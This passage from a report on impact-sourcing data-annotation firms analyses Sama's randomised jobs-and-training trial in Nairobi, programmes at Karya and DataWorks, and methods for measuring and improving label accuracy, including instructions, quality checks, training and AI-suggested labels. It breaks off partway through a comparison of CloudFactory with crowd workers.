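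The top 1% of earners made an average annual gain of 3.6 times. Karya attributes their success to continuous access to work and progress to better-paid tasks, rather than to education. If this is right, the shortage of tasks holds most workers back more than any lack of skill. In West Bengal the app supplied 1,000 new tasks every week, which gave the women a steadiness of work that many home workers on ordinary platforms lack. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes a Venezuelan mother who logged on at four in the morning because the tasks might be gone fifteen minutes later. Half of the 30 Latin American annotators in the accompanying survey said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently. The survey is weak evidence, since its respondents chose to take part and its author is affiliated with an annotation company, but it shows how a flexible job can turn into unpaid waiting.

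Karya's typical worker is a woman in her early twenties who has finished or nearly finished secondary school and has no formal job. Some of the people it features are much better qualified. One is an electrical engineer who gave up her career to look after her children, and another is a pharmacist who has a young daughter and was looking for flexible work. Neither would count as excluded if schooling were the test, but childcare limited the work they could take, and working from home removes that barrier.

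Other firms may find Karya's finances hard to copy. Karya says that 81% of its revenue from data contracts in its last financial year went to workers as wages. That would leave 19% for software, checking, recruitment and everything else, but Karya also has donors, whose money in 2025 supported training, trials in new countries and senior staff. A supplier without donors would have to charge clients for these things or pay workers a smaller share. Karya also lets other organisations use its platform, and groups in Kenya and Ethiopia have begun to do so. That would at least save them the cost of building their own.

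### Adapting the work to disabled workers

Disabilities can exclude people from work in different ways. A wheelchair user may need a ramp and an accessible toilet, or may prefer to work at home. A blind person can't outline pedestrians in a photograph but may be very good at transcribing speech. Abraham and colleagues describe BSpeak, an earlier platform on which people with visual impairments earned money by transcribing English audio, speaking the text instead of typing it. The client still received an ordinary transcript and could judge it by the usual standard, which makes BSpeak a sensible model for other adaptations.

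In the Kolhapur slum, the barrier was mainly other people's attitudes. Most families there had at least one member with leprosy, and because of the stigma most participants were unemployed or begged at temples and mosques. The older participants, who had leprosy themselves, struggled with the phone at first, but their children and grandchildren helped them, and everyone finished all 3,000 sentences. Working by phone avoided the stigma, since no employer or colleague had to accept them in an office, but did nothing to reduce it. A job at home can also be a way of keeping people out of sight when they would like to work alongside others.

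For some projects, a disability qualifies a person for the work. In 2025 Karya supported Project Euphonia, a Google project to improve the recognition of atypical speech. Such a system has to learn from recordings that only people with atypical speech can supply.

Claims that disabled annotators have special talents are more doubtful. Employers in China, India and the United States have hired disabled annotators, and one American company, Enabled Intelligence, employs analysts who are neurodivergent, meaning they have autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or a similar condition. Such teams could be marketed on the claim that autistic people notice details that others miss, or that deaf people are harder to distract. This pitch has some merit because it gives clients a reason other than charity to buy, and it may persuade managers to replace interviews, which test conversational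 skill, with a sample of the actual work.

A claim that a whole group shares a talent will be false for many of its members. A manager who believes the stereotype may assign repetitive checking to an autistic annotator who finds it as dull as anyone else does. A firm that tells clients its staff are happy doing the same task for years also has a ready excuse for not promoting them. A disabled applicant who is competent but has no special talent, like most employees, may not be hired.

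High accuracy at such a firm would not prove the claim either. If a company gives 500 autistic applicants a visual test and hires the best 50, those 50 will be good at visual work, but so would the best 50 from almost any other group. To find out whether the condition makes a difference, the firm would have to give disabled and non-disabled applicants the same test and compare all the scores, including those of rejected applicants. A client that only wants good labels can judge suppliers by their results without this comparison.

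To judge whether a firm treats disabled workers well, a client needs evidence from outside the sales team. The client should ask for a list of adaptations, such as written instructions, screen readers or a quiet room, and find out whether the firm or the worker paid for them. Payroll records would show whether disabled staff earn the same as colleagues who do the same task, and how many have become team leaders. The client should also interview some workers without a manager present, using a sign-language interpreter from outside the firm if needed.

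### A full-time job in a rich country

DataWorks, a small programme that began in Georgia Tech's computing college in Atlanta, takes almost the opposite approach to Karya. It recruits people from poor neighbourhoods and groups underrepresented in computing, and makes them full employees of the university. In 2022 they earned $17.35 an hour for a regular 40-hour week, with health care and other benefits, and the programme supplied the computers and workspace.

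They also deal with clients directly. Depending on the project, they may get training from the client at the start, ask questions as they work and present the results at the end. In one project they identified and summarised the events in nearly 900 cartoons. Some of the work resembles the image and text labelling on crowd platforms, but much of it involves cleaning and organising spreadsheets, which many more employers need. The aim is for people to move on to solid middle-class jobs working with data.

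At that wage, one worker costs $694 a week before benefits, so DataWorks can't compete on price with a supplier in Kenya or India for simple outlining work. It makes more sense for clients who need to talk to the annotators, or for a university that would otherwise send its own labelling to a crowd platform. The arrangement doesn't help people who can't leave home or can't work full time. Those who can do both get regular hours, steady pay and contact with clients, none of which Karya's workers can count on. The programme is meant to lead to further jobs, so its results should be measured by how many former workers now have them, compared with similar people who applied and did not get a place.

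## Training people with and without a job at the end

An impact-sourcing firm needs a client's order before it can hire, so it can usually train more people than it can employ. Training people it can't hire makes sense only if the skills help them find work elsewhere. Researchers tested whether Sama's course in Nairobi did this, using a lottery to assign people to the course alone, the course plus a chance of a job at Sama, or neither.

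### Fifty hours in a classroom

Sama's free course, Artificial Intelligence 101 (AI 101), ran for ten days, five hours a day. Trainees learned basic computer skills, then the skills needed for annotation and similar outsourced work. Most of the course was technical, but it ended with a basic module on finding and applying for jobs. From 2015 to the end of 2020, 4,134 people graduated, 51% of them women.

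When the course was called Samasource Digital Basics, the firm also offered free childcare during classes, interview clothes, a mentor and money for travel to interviews. S4YE reports that many parents could not have attended without the childcare. The Star (2023) reported that Sama later planned broader training in computer vision, machine learning, annotation, communication, teamwork and problem-solving.

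Applicants had to be between 18 and 35, have a secondary-school certificate and speak good English. An online form screened out those who did not. The course was therefore not meant for people like the primary-school leavers in Samasource's first cohort, most of whom failed.

### A lottery for 1,115 applicants

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, compared three groups of eligible applicants:

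- The control group (281 people) did not get a place on the course and could not apply again for one to two years.
- The training-only group (286 people) got a place on the course but no referral to Sama. They could apply for jobs anywhere else, including at Sama's partner firms.
- The referral group (548 people) got a place on the course, and Sama considered them for jobs afterwards. They still had to pass its interviews and other checks, though they strongly expected to get in.

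Sama's trainers had to tell people in the control group that they would get nothing. The firm's impact manager explained in an interview (Mehta and Shearer, in *Measuring Impact Right*) that it drew lots in front of applicants to show that this was just bad luck. She also said the firm wanted the trial as proof that its business model worked, so it had a stake in the result.

The referral group is nearly twice as large as the others because Sama won a big contract during the trial and needed staff quickly. For three months, everyone who won a place on the course also got a referral. The researchers adjusted for the month people enrolled, which should keep the comparison fair. But Sama was hiring heavily for part of the trial, and a referral to a firm with no new orders would help people much less.

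About half the referral group worked at Sama at some point, usually starting three or four months after the course. Interviewers phoned everyone at the start, after about 16 months and after about two and a half years. At the start, the average applicant was 24 and about 60% were unemployed. The control group happened to be working more then, nearly 12 hours a week compared with 6 or 7 in the other groups. This difference would, if anything, make the programme look slightly worse than it was.

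### Results after two and a half years

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of course and referral | Effect of course alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | 13,440 | +4,973 (37%) | +2,033 (15%), not significant |
| Unemployed | 30% | −10 percentage points | −1 point, not significant |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +6.0 (22%) | +0.7, not significant |

The referral group earned nearly $50 a month more at the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2,000 to 7,900 shillings, so the true gain could be from 15% to 59%.

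The control group's progress shows why a before-and-after comparison is misleading. Its average earnings rose from 3,686 shillings to 13,440, and its unemployment rate halved, without any help from Sama. Its members were in their early twenties and looking for work, and many found it. A firm that tracked only the referral group would have reported a gain of nearly 15,000 shillings, about two-thirds of which would have happened anyway. S4YE claims that income rose fourfold, from under $2 a day to $8, but the control group's earnings also rose 3.6-fold.

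The pandemic also inflated the result. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced its first national restrictions in March 2020. Earnings in the control group fell sharply, while Sama's staff kept working from home. Among people interviewed before the restrictions, the gain from course and referral was 3,769 shillings, or 27%, and the increase in hours was no longer significant. Atkin and colleagues reasonably take the similar direction and size of these results as reassurance that the pandemic did not drive the effect, but 27% is a better forecast for a normal year than 37%.

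Both the researchers and Sama emphasise the larger effect on women. Women in the referral group earned 60% more than women in the control group, while men earned 26% more. In shillings, the gains were much closer, at 6,146 for women and 4,398 for men, and given the margins of error the difference could easily be chance. The percentages differ so much mainly because women in the control group earned only 10,214 shillings, against 17,219 for men. On average, women in the referral group still earned slightly less than men in the control group.

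### From the effect of an offer to the effect of a job

The 4,973-shilling figure, like the West Bengal result on second job offers, is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes people who skipped the course, failed the interview or turned the job down. If a firm refers 100 people and hires 50, and each hire gains 10,000 shillings a month while the others gain nothing, the average gain is 5,000. This average is the right number for judging an offer, since no programme can make everyone accept or qualify.

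Dividing the trial's effects by the share of people hired gives the effect per job. The referral raised the share who had ever worked at Sama by 50 percentage points, so each effect doubles, to about 9,900 shillings a month and a 21-point fall in unemployment per person hired. This assumes that the programme helped only through the job, and that the course had no effect by itself.

Atkin and colleagues also estimated the effects of the job and the course separately. They used the training-only group to estimate the effect of finishing the course, and attributed the rest of the referral group's gain to the job.

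| After 2.5 years | Job, by simple doubling | Job, as Atkin and colleagues estimate it | Course, as Atkin and colleagues estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings (shillings) | +9,900 | +4,932, not significant | +3,062, not significant |
| Unemployed | −21 points | −19 points | −1 point, not significant |
| Hours worked per week | +12 | +10.5 | +1.2, not significant |

The two methods agree on unemployment and roughly on hours, but their earnings estimates differ by a factor of two. This is because the second method treats the 15% gain in the training-only group as an effect of the course, though it may well be chance. The referral raised the share who finished the course by about 80 percentage points and the share who worked at Sama by 50. With the second method's estimates of 3,062 shillings for the course and 4,932 for the job, 0.8 × 3,062 plus 0.5 × 4,932 gives about 4,900 shillings,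 close to the total gain, and half of that is attributed to the course. If the course added nothing, the whole gain came from the job, and the estimate for the job rises to about 9,900. A reasonable estimate is that a Sama job added 5,000 to 10,000 shillings a month, with a wide margin of error on either side.

The unemployment figure is more useful to a buyer. For every 100 people Sama hired, about 21 more had a job two and a half years later than would have otherwise. Most of the other 79 would have had a job anyway, and for them the programme mainly changed the kind of work they did.

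The referral moved 38 people in every 100 into digital work. The survey of industries shows that about 10 of these 38 would otherwise have been unemployed, 8 would have worked in shops or transport, and 6 in hotels, catering or domestic service. The rest would have worked in factories, building sites, offices and entertainment. The share with a salaried job rose from 32% to 63%, and self-employment fell. Many people therefore moved from casual work to a regular salary, though it would be too strong to say that Sama created a livelihood for each person it hired.

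Earnings rose by a factor of 1.37 and hours by 1.22, so average pay per hour rose by only about 12% (1.37 ÷ 1.22 = 1.12). Most of the gain in earnings came from more hours, and much of the increase in hours came from more people having a job at all. The share in work rose from 70% to 80%, a factor of 1.15, which leaves a factor of about 1.06 for longer weeks among those who were working. These are rough sums, because they use averages for whole groups. The main benefit of Sama's programme was more and steadier work, at somewhat better hourly pay than people would otherwise have had.

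### What happened to people who got only the course

At the interview after 16 months, the training-only group was doing slightly worse than the control group on every main measure. Its average earnings were 596 shillings lower, a difference well within chance. The only significant difference appeared when the researchers put earnings on a scale that works much like a logarithm but can include zeros. The group averaged 0.76 lower on that scale. Going from no earnings to 15,000 shillings moves a person up by about 10.3, so seven more people in every 100 earning nothing would lower the average by roughly 0.76. This is consistent with the group's unemployment rate, which was 6 percentage points higher than the control group's, though not significantly so.

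The course initially raised the share of people in digital jobs to 17%, against 7% in the control group. But the share working in shops and transport was 13 points lower, and not all of those people had found something better. Atkin and colleagues think the course raised people's hopes of a well-paid technical job without giving them a way to get one, so some turned down ordinary work while they waited. By the final interview, the advantage in digital jobs had shrunk to 5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

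The experiment itself may have caused part of the dip. Sama told the training-only group that they would become eligible for its jobs if they waited about a year, but the trial ran longer than planned, a backlog of candidates built up, and they never became eligible. Some may have been waiting for a job at Sama in particular, in which case a charity running a similar course would not see the same dip.

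The researchers checked this by comparing people whose second interview came sooner with those whose interview came later. If people had been waiting out the year, those interviewed after more than 12 or 15 months should have stopped waiting and found other work, but they were doing slightly worse. This is only weak evidence against the waiting explanation, because the differences were far from statistically significant and some people may have kept waiting well beyond the year. The reasons people gave for being unemployed don't help much either. In the control group, 78% of the unemployed said they couldn't find work, but someone holding out for a better job might give the same answer.

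After two and a half years, men and women in the training-only group seemed to have fared differently. Men earned 22% more than men in the control group. Women earned about the same as their control group, worked slightly fewer hours and were slightly more likely to be unemployed. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, and the gap between men and women is only borderline significant even on the more sensitive earnings scale. The evidence that women never recovered from the dip is therefore weak, but there is no sign that the course alone helped them.

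Testing whether the referral made a difference requires comparing the two groups directly. It isn't enough that the group with the referral gained significantly and the group without it did not. For earnings, the p-value for the direct comparison was 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the groups had done equally well. Before the pandemic it was 0.56, which is no evidence of a difference. The evidence for the referral is stronger for unemployment and hours, where the p-value was 0.014 for both. It is strongest for women's earnings, where the p-value was 0.001, whereas men did almost as well with the course alone.

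J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, states that training alone did not increase employment or earnings. This is too strong for earnings, because the researchers designed the trial to detect a rise in income of 25% or more, and it could easily have missed a real gain of 15%. The confidence interval for the course alone runs from a loss of 10% to a gain of 41%. A funder can conclude that nobody has shown the course to work without a job at the end, and that it probably had a cost in the first year or so.

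### Similar courses elsewhere

Other trials make the same pattern more believable. *Bridging Skills and Employment* (Freund, Novella and Rosas, 2025) reviews nine rigorous studies of digital-skills programmes. The programme closest to AI 101 was an 85-hour course in Nigeria that prepared university graduates for outsourcing and technology jobs. Two years later, people offered the course were only 1.7 percentage points more likely to work in technology, and the course had no significant effect on overall employment or income.

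In Argentina and Colombia, a coding course for women raised the share in jobs that involved coding by 6.7 percentage points, but lowered the share with any job by 7.2 points. The interviews took place within five months of the course, so the drop in employment could reflect the same kind of waiting as in Nairobi. Freund and colleagues mention holding out for technology jobs as a possible reason several programmes did not raise employment.

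Some of the largest gains came from programmes that included a placement with an employer. In Haiti, people who took a data course followed by an internship were 34 percentage points more likely to have a job about a year later, and three-quarters of the employed graduates had stayed with the company where they interned. In the United States, the gains from a programming course came mainly from people who also finished an apprenticeship. Neither study assigned places by lottery, and both courses taught more advanced skills than annotation, at about $6,000 and $7,500 a person. The results support the idea that training works best when it includes a placement with an employer, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be for annotators.

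Training may still improve the kind of job people get. In a randomised trial in Ghana, Frohnweiler and colleagues (2026) found that a skills programme improved job quality and quality of life but did not affect employment. People involved in such programmes had expected too much, and when the researchers showed them the results, they revised their views less than the evidence warranted.

Sama had its own reasons to report the trial selectively. *RCT Results from MIT*, a post by its chief executive, presented the trial as validation of the firm's model and gave the gains for the referral group. It described the training-only group but gave no results for it, so a buyer or donor who read only the post would not learn that a Sama course had no proven benefit without a Sama job.

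### The effect of a possible job on trainees' effort

People also put more effort into the course when it might lead to a job. In Sama's attendance records, the referral group was 10 percentage points more likely than the training-only group to attend and 14 points more likely to finish. The share of quizzes it completed was also 18 points higher, though this figure covers 262 people because Sama began recording quizzes only in late 2017.

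Quiz scores were about the same in both groups. The prospect of a job seems to have kept people coming to class without making them learn noticeably more from each lesson, although the sample could have been too small to show a modest difference. The trial did not measure whether training improved the accuracy of the participants' labels.

A firm may be tempted to hint at jobs it may not have. S4YE reports that, before the trial, Samasource's trainees assumed a job would follow and lost heart when it did not, so the firm began telling trainees that some would have to find their own work. It is better to count the vacancies first and size the course to match. In the trial, about six people started work at Sama for every ten who finished the course with a referral, so a firm with 60 vacancies and similar hiring standards would need about 100 graduates.

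### Savings, family support and life satisfaction

After two and a half years, the referral group rated their lives half a rung higher than the control group did, on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). That is a moderate effect, about a third of a standard deviation, and the control group's average was 4.7. The referral group was also more hopeful about life five years ahead, by about 0.3 of a rung. The training-only group was no more satisfied than the control group and slightly less hopeful, though the difference in hope was only borderline significant.

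The referral group was 10 percentage points more likely to have a bank account and 11 percentage points more likely to have savings. J-PAL also reports that they had saved 59% more, or 7,724 shillings. That figure is much less reliable, since only 342 people gave an amount and the difference was borderline significant. The difference also disappears when very large values are given less weight, which suggests that a few big savers account for it.

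Money from relatives and the government fell by 1,045 shillings a month in the referral group. This offset about a fifth of the 4,973 shillings in extra earnings, so the workers were better off by about 3,900 shillings. If relatives could stop sending money to a son or daughter, they benefited too, but an impact report based only on workers' wages would leave this out.

The training-only group also received less money from relatives, even at 16 months, when its earnings had dipped. Atkin and colleagues suggest that some may have felt more self-reliant, or hidden their difficulties from relatives out of embarrassment. If some did hide their difficulties, the course left some people with less money from both work and relatives.

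### People who had left Sama

By the final interview, about one in eight of the referral group had worked at Sama and left. They earned about 8,200 shillings more than the control group, not far below the 9,700 for those still there. This suggests that other employers valued experience at Sama. After 16 months, leavers had been only about 3,400 shillings ahead of the control group.

The lottery randomized only the referrals, not who passed the interview or who left. People may have left because they had found a better-paid job, which they might have found without Sama. The result also depends on about 60 or 70 people, so a few high salaries could account for much of it. Leavers earned more on average but were about as likely to be unemployed as the control group, so some had evidently done very well while others had no job.

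There is slight evidence that Sama had not simply picked the people who would have earned most anyway. If it had, those in the referral group who never worked there should have earned less than the control group. The two groups earned almost the same. But the margin of error is more than 3,000 shillings either way, and the course may have raised the referral group's earnings a little, so the leavers' result remains suggestive.

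### Missing answers and missing comparisons

At 16 months, about 91% of the control group answered the interviewers, but only 62% of the referral group did. The researchers say that people were busy at work, and the response rate improved once interviewers began calling outside working hours. If people were missed because they were working, the early results understate the benefit.

That explanation is not quite complete, because the share of respondents who had ever worked at Sama stayed at about half even as the response rate rose to 86% at the final interview. If most of the people missed earlier had been working there, that share should have risen too. They may have been busy with other jobs, but it is safer to rely on the final results because the referral and control groups responded at nearly the same rate. The training-only group's response rate was 5.5 points lower than the control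 group's, which adds a little more doubt to the training-only results.

The trial had no group that got a job without the course, so it can't show whether Sama needed AI 101 or could have hired the same people and taught them on the first project. Atkin and colleagues write that the course let Sama hire more marginalised people who would otherwise have failed its hiring process. That is plausible. A firm could test it by waiving the course for a random half of its eligible applicants and comparing how many in each half pass the interview, how quickly they reach the client's accuracy target and how long they stay.

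The trial also doesn't cover the most excluded workers. Everyone in it had finished secondary school, spoke English and had sought out a computer course, and 70% of the control group already had a bank account. A village school-leaver might gain more from the same job because they have fewer alternatives, but would be less likely to pass the interview, so the average effect of an offer could be larger or smaller.

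The trial doesn't show whether a job at an impact-sourcing firm does more good than one at a conventional firm, which a buyer choosing between suppliers would also want to know. The control group got no job offer, so the trial measures the value of a chance at a Sama job, which then paid about 2.5 times Kenya's formal minimum wage. A similar job at a conventional firm might have raised the same person's earnings just as much. If so, the advantage of impact sourcing would lie in whom the firm hires, and would shrink as it hired more graduates with other options.

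The 2021 report appears to be the latest version of the study, so these questions remain open. Oxford's Mind and Behaviour Research Group has designed a trial in Nairobi that would help answer them. A recruitment company would randomly choose which qualified candidates to shortlist for call-centre jobs, and the researchers would compare their later work and earnings with those of the candidates left off. This would measure the effect of a digital job without a training course. To compare types of employer, researchers would have to refer people from the same pool at random to an impact-sourcing firm or a conventional one, and include those the conventional firm turned away in the comparison.

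## Getting accurate labels and comparing suppliers

Clients are paying for accurate labels, whatever the job does for the worker. Accuracy depends on the client's instructions, the training, the checks and the annotators, so a client comparing suppliers has to separate the effects of these factors.

### Error rates, overlap and agreement

The most direct way to measure accuracy is to compare annotators' labels with gold labels, which trusted experts have set. An annotator who mislabels 4 of 100 gold items has an error rate of 4%. A supplier can hide gold items among ordinary ones, so that annotators take the same care over both.

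Gold labels have to be more accurate than the work they test. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016, *A Glimpse Far into the Future*) judged crowd workers' image descriptions and answers by the majority vote of three other workers. When the researchers checked 1,000 of these votes themselves, they agreed with 98.2%. Votes like these are accurate enough to spot a weak annotator, but not accurate enough to rank two suppliers that each get about 1% of labels wrong.

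An annotator's outline rarely matches the gold outline exactly, so researchers score how much the two overlap. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If the gold outline covers 1,000 pixels, the annotator's covers 1,100 and they share 950, the score is 1,900 ÷ 2,100, or about 0.90. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. An outline of a large object can score well despite a sloppy edge, so some projects also measure the distance between the two borders.

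Without gold labels, a firm can compare annotators with each other, for example by having two people look at the same 100 street images and say whether each contains a pedestrian.

| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 40 | 10 |
| A says no | 5 | 45 |

They agree on 85 images, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. A says yes to 50% of the images and B to 45%. Two people guessing at those rates would both say yes 22.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.45) and both say no 27.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.55), so they would agree on half the images. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining, non-chance agreement that the annotators achieved:

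(0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The correction matters most for rare objects. Suppose two annotators check 100 images for cyclists. Both mark a cyclist in 2 images, neither does in 90, and each marks a cyclist in 4 images where the other doesn't. They agree on 92% of the images, but guessing at the same rates would produce 89% agreement. Kappa is only 0.29, so a buyer can learn very little from a supplier's claim of 92% agreement on a rare object.

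A high kappa does not prove that the labels are right, because two annotators who misread the instructions in the same way will still agree.

### Instructions with pictures

In the best experiment on instructions, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) asked four annotation companies and workers on Mechanical Turk to outline every surgical instrument in 234 frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Each of the five suppliers labelled every frame four times under each of three sets of instructions, which made 14,040 annotated images. The first set had 168 words, the second had 446 and included counterexamples and unusual cases, and the third had 961 and added pictures. Each annotator worked with only one set.

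The longer text made almost no difference. Adding pictures reduced severe errors at all five suppliers, by 14% to 52% compared with the longer text. A severe error here means missing an instrument entirely or outlining something that isn't one. Once annotators had found an instrument, they outlined it about equally well under all three sets. The pictures mainly helped them recognise instruments in difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossed instruments.

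The picture version also had twice as many words as the longer text, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement. The companies chose their own staff for each round, and one could have put better people on the last. But the crowd workers improved too, so staffing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

In a survey of 298 annotators at five companies, respondents named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their daily work, ahead of lapses in concentration and poor images. They also expected longer text in the instructions to help, but it did not.

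The client usually writes the instructions, so the client causes some of any supplier's errors. Rädsch and colleagues point out that clients and annotators often have different first languages, which makes pictures in the instructions more useful. Pictures should help an impact-sourcing firm whose recruits read English slowly, though their experiment did not compare annotators by schooling or language.

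### What a second check adds

The follow-up study, *Quality Assured*, measured how much annotation companies improve their labels by checking them before delivery. A software company that handled the orders gave the researchers each annotation company's labels from before and after its checkers corrected them. A client would not normally see both versions. The table gives the rate of severe errors at each stage.

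| Company | Short text | Longer text | Longer text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

With the short text, checking did almost nothing at three companies and made results worse at the fourth. The checkers had the same instructions, so they had little basis for judging any better than the annotators. Replacing the short text with the picture version, without any checking, lowered the rate by 5 to 9 percentage points.

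*Quality Assured* describes the benefit of checking as marginal at best. That is fair for companies 1 and 4, and for the overlap scores, which rose by less than 2% at every company once the annotators had the fuller instructions. But checkers at companies 2 and 3 removed about a third of the severe errors under the longer text instructions and about a quarter under the picture version, so the description is too harsh for those two. A buyer can find out how much a company's checking helps by asking for a sample of labels from before and after the check.

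The number of corrections is a poor measure of label quality. Company 1's checkers changed about one image in three and company 4's about one in ten, yet company 4 delivered better labels under both of the fuller sets of instructions. Its annotators may have left less to correct. Checking was most likely to improve images in which an instrument was dim, partly hidden or crossed by another, so a firm could send those to a checker and accept the easier ones unchecked.

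Another way to save money is to check only a sample of the labels. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), annotators judged videos. Each annotator first did 30 practice items and went over any mistakes. The researchers then inspected a random 20% of every batch. If more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong, a different annotator redid the whole batch.

A rule like this lets some bad batches through. Suppose a batch of 200 labels contains 30 errors, a rate of 15%. An inspector who looks at 40 labels will find six errors on average, but about a quarter of the time will find four or fewer and pass the batch. Larger samples make this less likely, as does keeping a running total of each annotator's errors across several batches.

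### Whether training makes annotators more accurate

Annotators discover many of their questions only by trying the work. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) presents a collection of tweets labelled for arguments with an unstated step. Candidate annotators first did a screening task. An expert then explained the guidelines to those who passed, had them label a practice batch alone and discussed their repeated mistakes with them before the real labelling began.

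Some projects need more training than the few days usual in Indian annotation companies. New annotators for a database of terrorist attacks attend about eight hours of presentations, and another stage takes 25 to 40 hours, according to *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025). All of that project's annotators have at least a master's degree. Experts need training too, because they may know the subject but not the project's rules, according to *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a review of how researchers manage annotation.

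The strongest evidence that feedback helps comes from a randomised trial, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021). Crowd workers wrote questions and answers for testing language software. The data were better when experts assessed their work, gave them feedback and made them qualify again before continuing. Feedback based on other crowd workers' assessments did not have the same benefit, because those assessors agreed with each other much less than the experts did. A firm whose newcomers learn by sitting beside a colleague should therefore make sure the colleague knows the right answers.

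Feedback may also help some people much more than others. The five graduate students who labelled French citizens' proposals for *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) had a feedback meeting after a third of the work. Median accuracy on one task rose from 63% to 77%, but the mean rose only from 64% to 66%. There was no comparison group without a meeting, so even the rise in the median may have another cause.

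Gold items can give annotators continuous feedback if the software shows the right answer after each mistake. However, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports earlier research which found that this feedback can bias annotators towards the particular cases they have seen, so the choice of examples matters.

Many training schemes also remove weak annotators, which makes it hard to tell how much anyone learned. The randomised trial had this problem because workers had to requalify. *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowd workers argue over disputed labels, used a quiz both to teach workers and to select them. Workers who scored too low could repeat the lesson only a limited number of times.

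Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Design Choices in Crowdsourcing Discourse Relation Annotations*, compared selecting and training workers with only selecting them, on a task about how one piece of text relates to the next. Doing both improved the labels but took a lot of time and money. Selecting good workers without training them gave labels of comparable quality.

That is a decent reason for a client using a crowd platform to skip the training, since the client loses very little by turning people away. An impact-sourcing firm has more to lose, because the people it turns away may be the excluded workers it set out to hire. Selection also depends on the quality of the test. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who order work on platforms and found that they often relied on improvised entry tests, some of them arbitrary.

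A firm that wants to show that its training works should test all trainees before and after, including those who drop out. Suppose 100 trainees start with an average error rate of 12%. If the firm keeps only the best 50, who averaged 6% on that first test, its average error rate halves even if nobody learns anything.

Practice without much feedback seems to make annotators faster more reliably than it makes them better at the task. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, asked 25 people to identify manipulation techniques in written dialogues. Each labelled the same 30 dialogues twice, before and after labelling about 175 others. The second time, they took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6 and felt more competent. Agreement between them rose only from 0.319 to 0.327 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than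 two annotators. It rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts and not at all among the teachers, parents and teenagers.

There were no gold labels, so the researchers also gave a language model 30 examples from each round and tested how well it could label the rest. It scored 0.536 with the later labels and 0.521 with the earlier ones. This suggests the labels improved a little, but much less than the annotators' growing confidence would imply.

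Hata and colleagues found the same stability over much longer periods. They followed Mechanical Turk workers who did at least 100 tasks, some of them over nine months. The workers became faster, but their average accuracy changed little, falling from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing parts of images and rising from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's answers. A worker's average accuracy on their first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points.

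These workers had no team leader to correct them, so employees with regular feedback may well improve more. The early prediction is useful either way. If someone struggles on the first day, experience alone probably won't solve the problem, so the firm can offer extra coaching or an easier task straight away.

### Correcting labels that an AI system made first

On many projects an AI system now suggests a label and the annotator accepts or corrects it, which saves time. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people each marked events in ten videos, five with AI suggestions and five without. The suggestions reduced the average time per video by 23%, from 190 seconds to 146.

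The annotators also agreed with each other more when they had suggestions. They may have placed the boundaries more carefully, or they may all have left the same suggestion in place. The videos were ambiguous and had no independent right answer, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy rose.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the correct answers. People caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit or similar slip and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the project's rules for which figures counted.

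When people had to type in the right figure every time they rejected a suggestion, they rejected fewer, so more errors got through. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct suggestions.

On this evidence, annotators who correct AI suggestions need more training in the project's rules than in spotting typing errors. Using AI suggestions also makes agreement between annotators a worse measure of quality, because annotators given the same wrong suggestion tend to make the same mistake.

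Overall accuracy can mislead too. If the AI system is right on 950 of 1,000 items, an annotator who accepts every suggestion scores 95% and catches none of the 50 errors. A firm should therefore plant some wrong suggestions among the gold items and report separately how many the annotators caught.

### Suppliers' claims about stable, trained staff

Impact-sourcing firms often tell clients that stable, well-trained staff make better data. iMerit's *Big Data Drives Boom For Microwork and Impact Sourcing* reports staff turnover below 3% and accuracy above 95%, and credits a stable workplace, training and on-site managers. Accuracy of 95% would be excellent for the surgical images but poor for copying numbers from a form. Samasource's president told Gaskell (2019), in *The Ghost Workers Powering The AI Economy*, that the firm was not the cheapest but stayed competitive through its retention and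 quality. Neither firm offered a comparison with another supplier.

CloudFactory does have a comparison. CloudFactory's *Crowd vs. Managed Team* describes a study in which Hivemind, a software company, gave the same tasks to CloudFactory's staff and to workers on a crowd platform. CloudFactory published the main results in a sponsored article by one of its vice-presidents:

- **Copying three numbers from a PDF:** the crowd got at least one wrong in 7% of cases, and CloudFactory's staff in 0.4%. Doubling the crowd's pay reduced its error rate to just under 5%.
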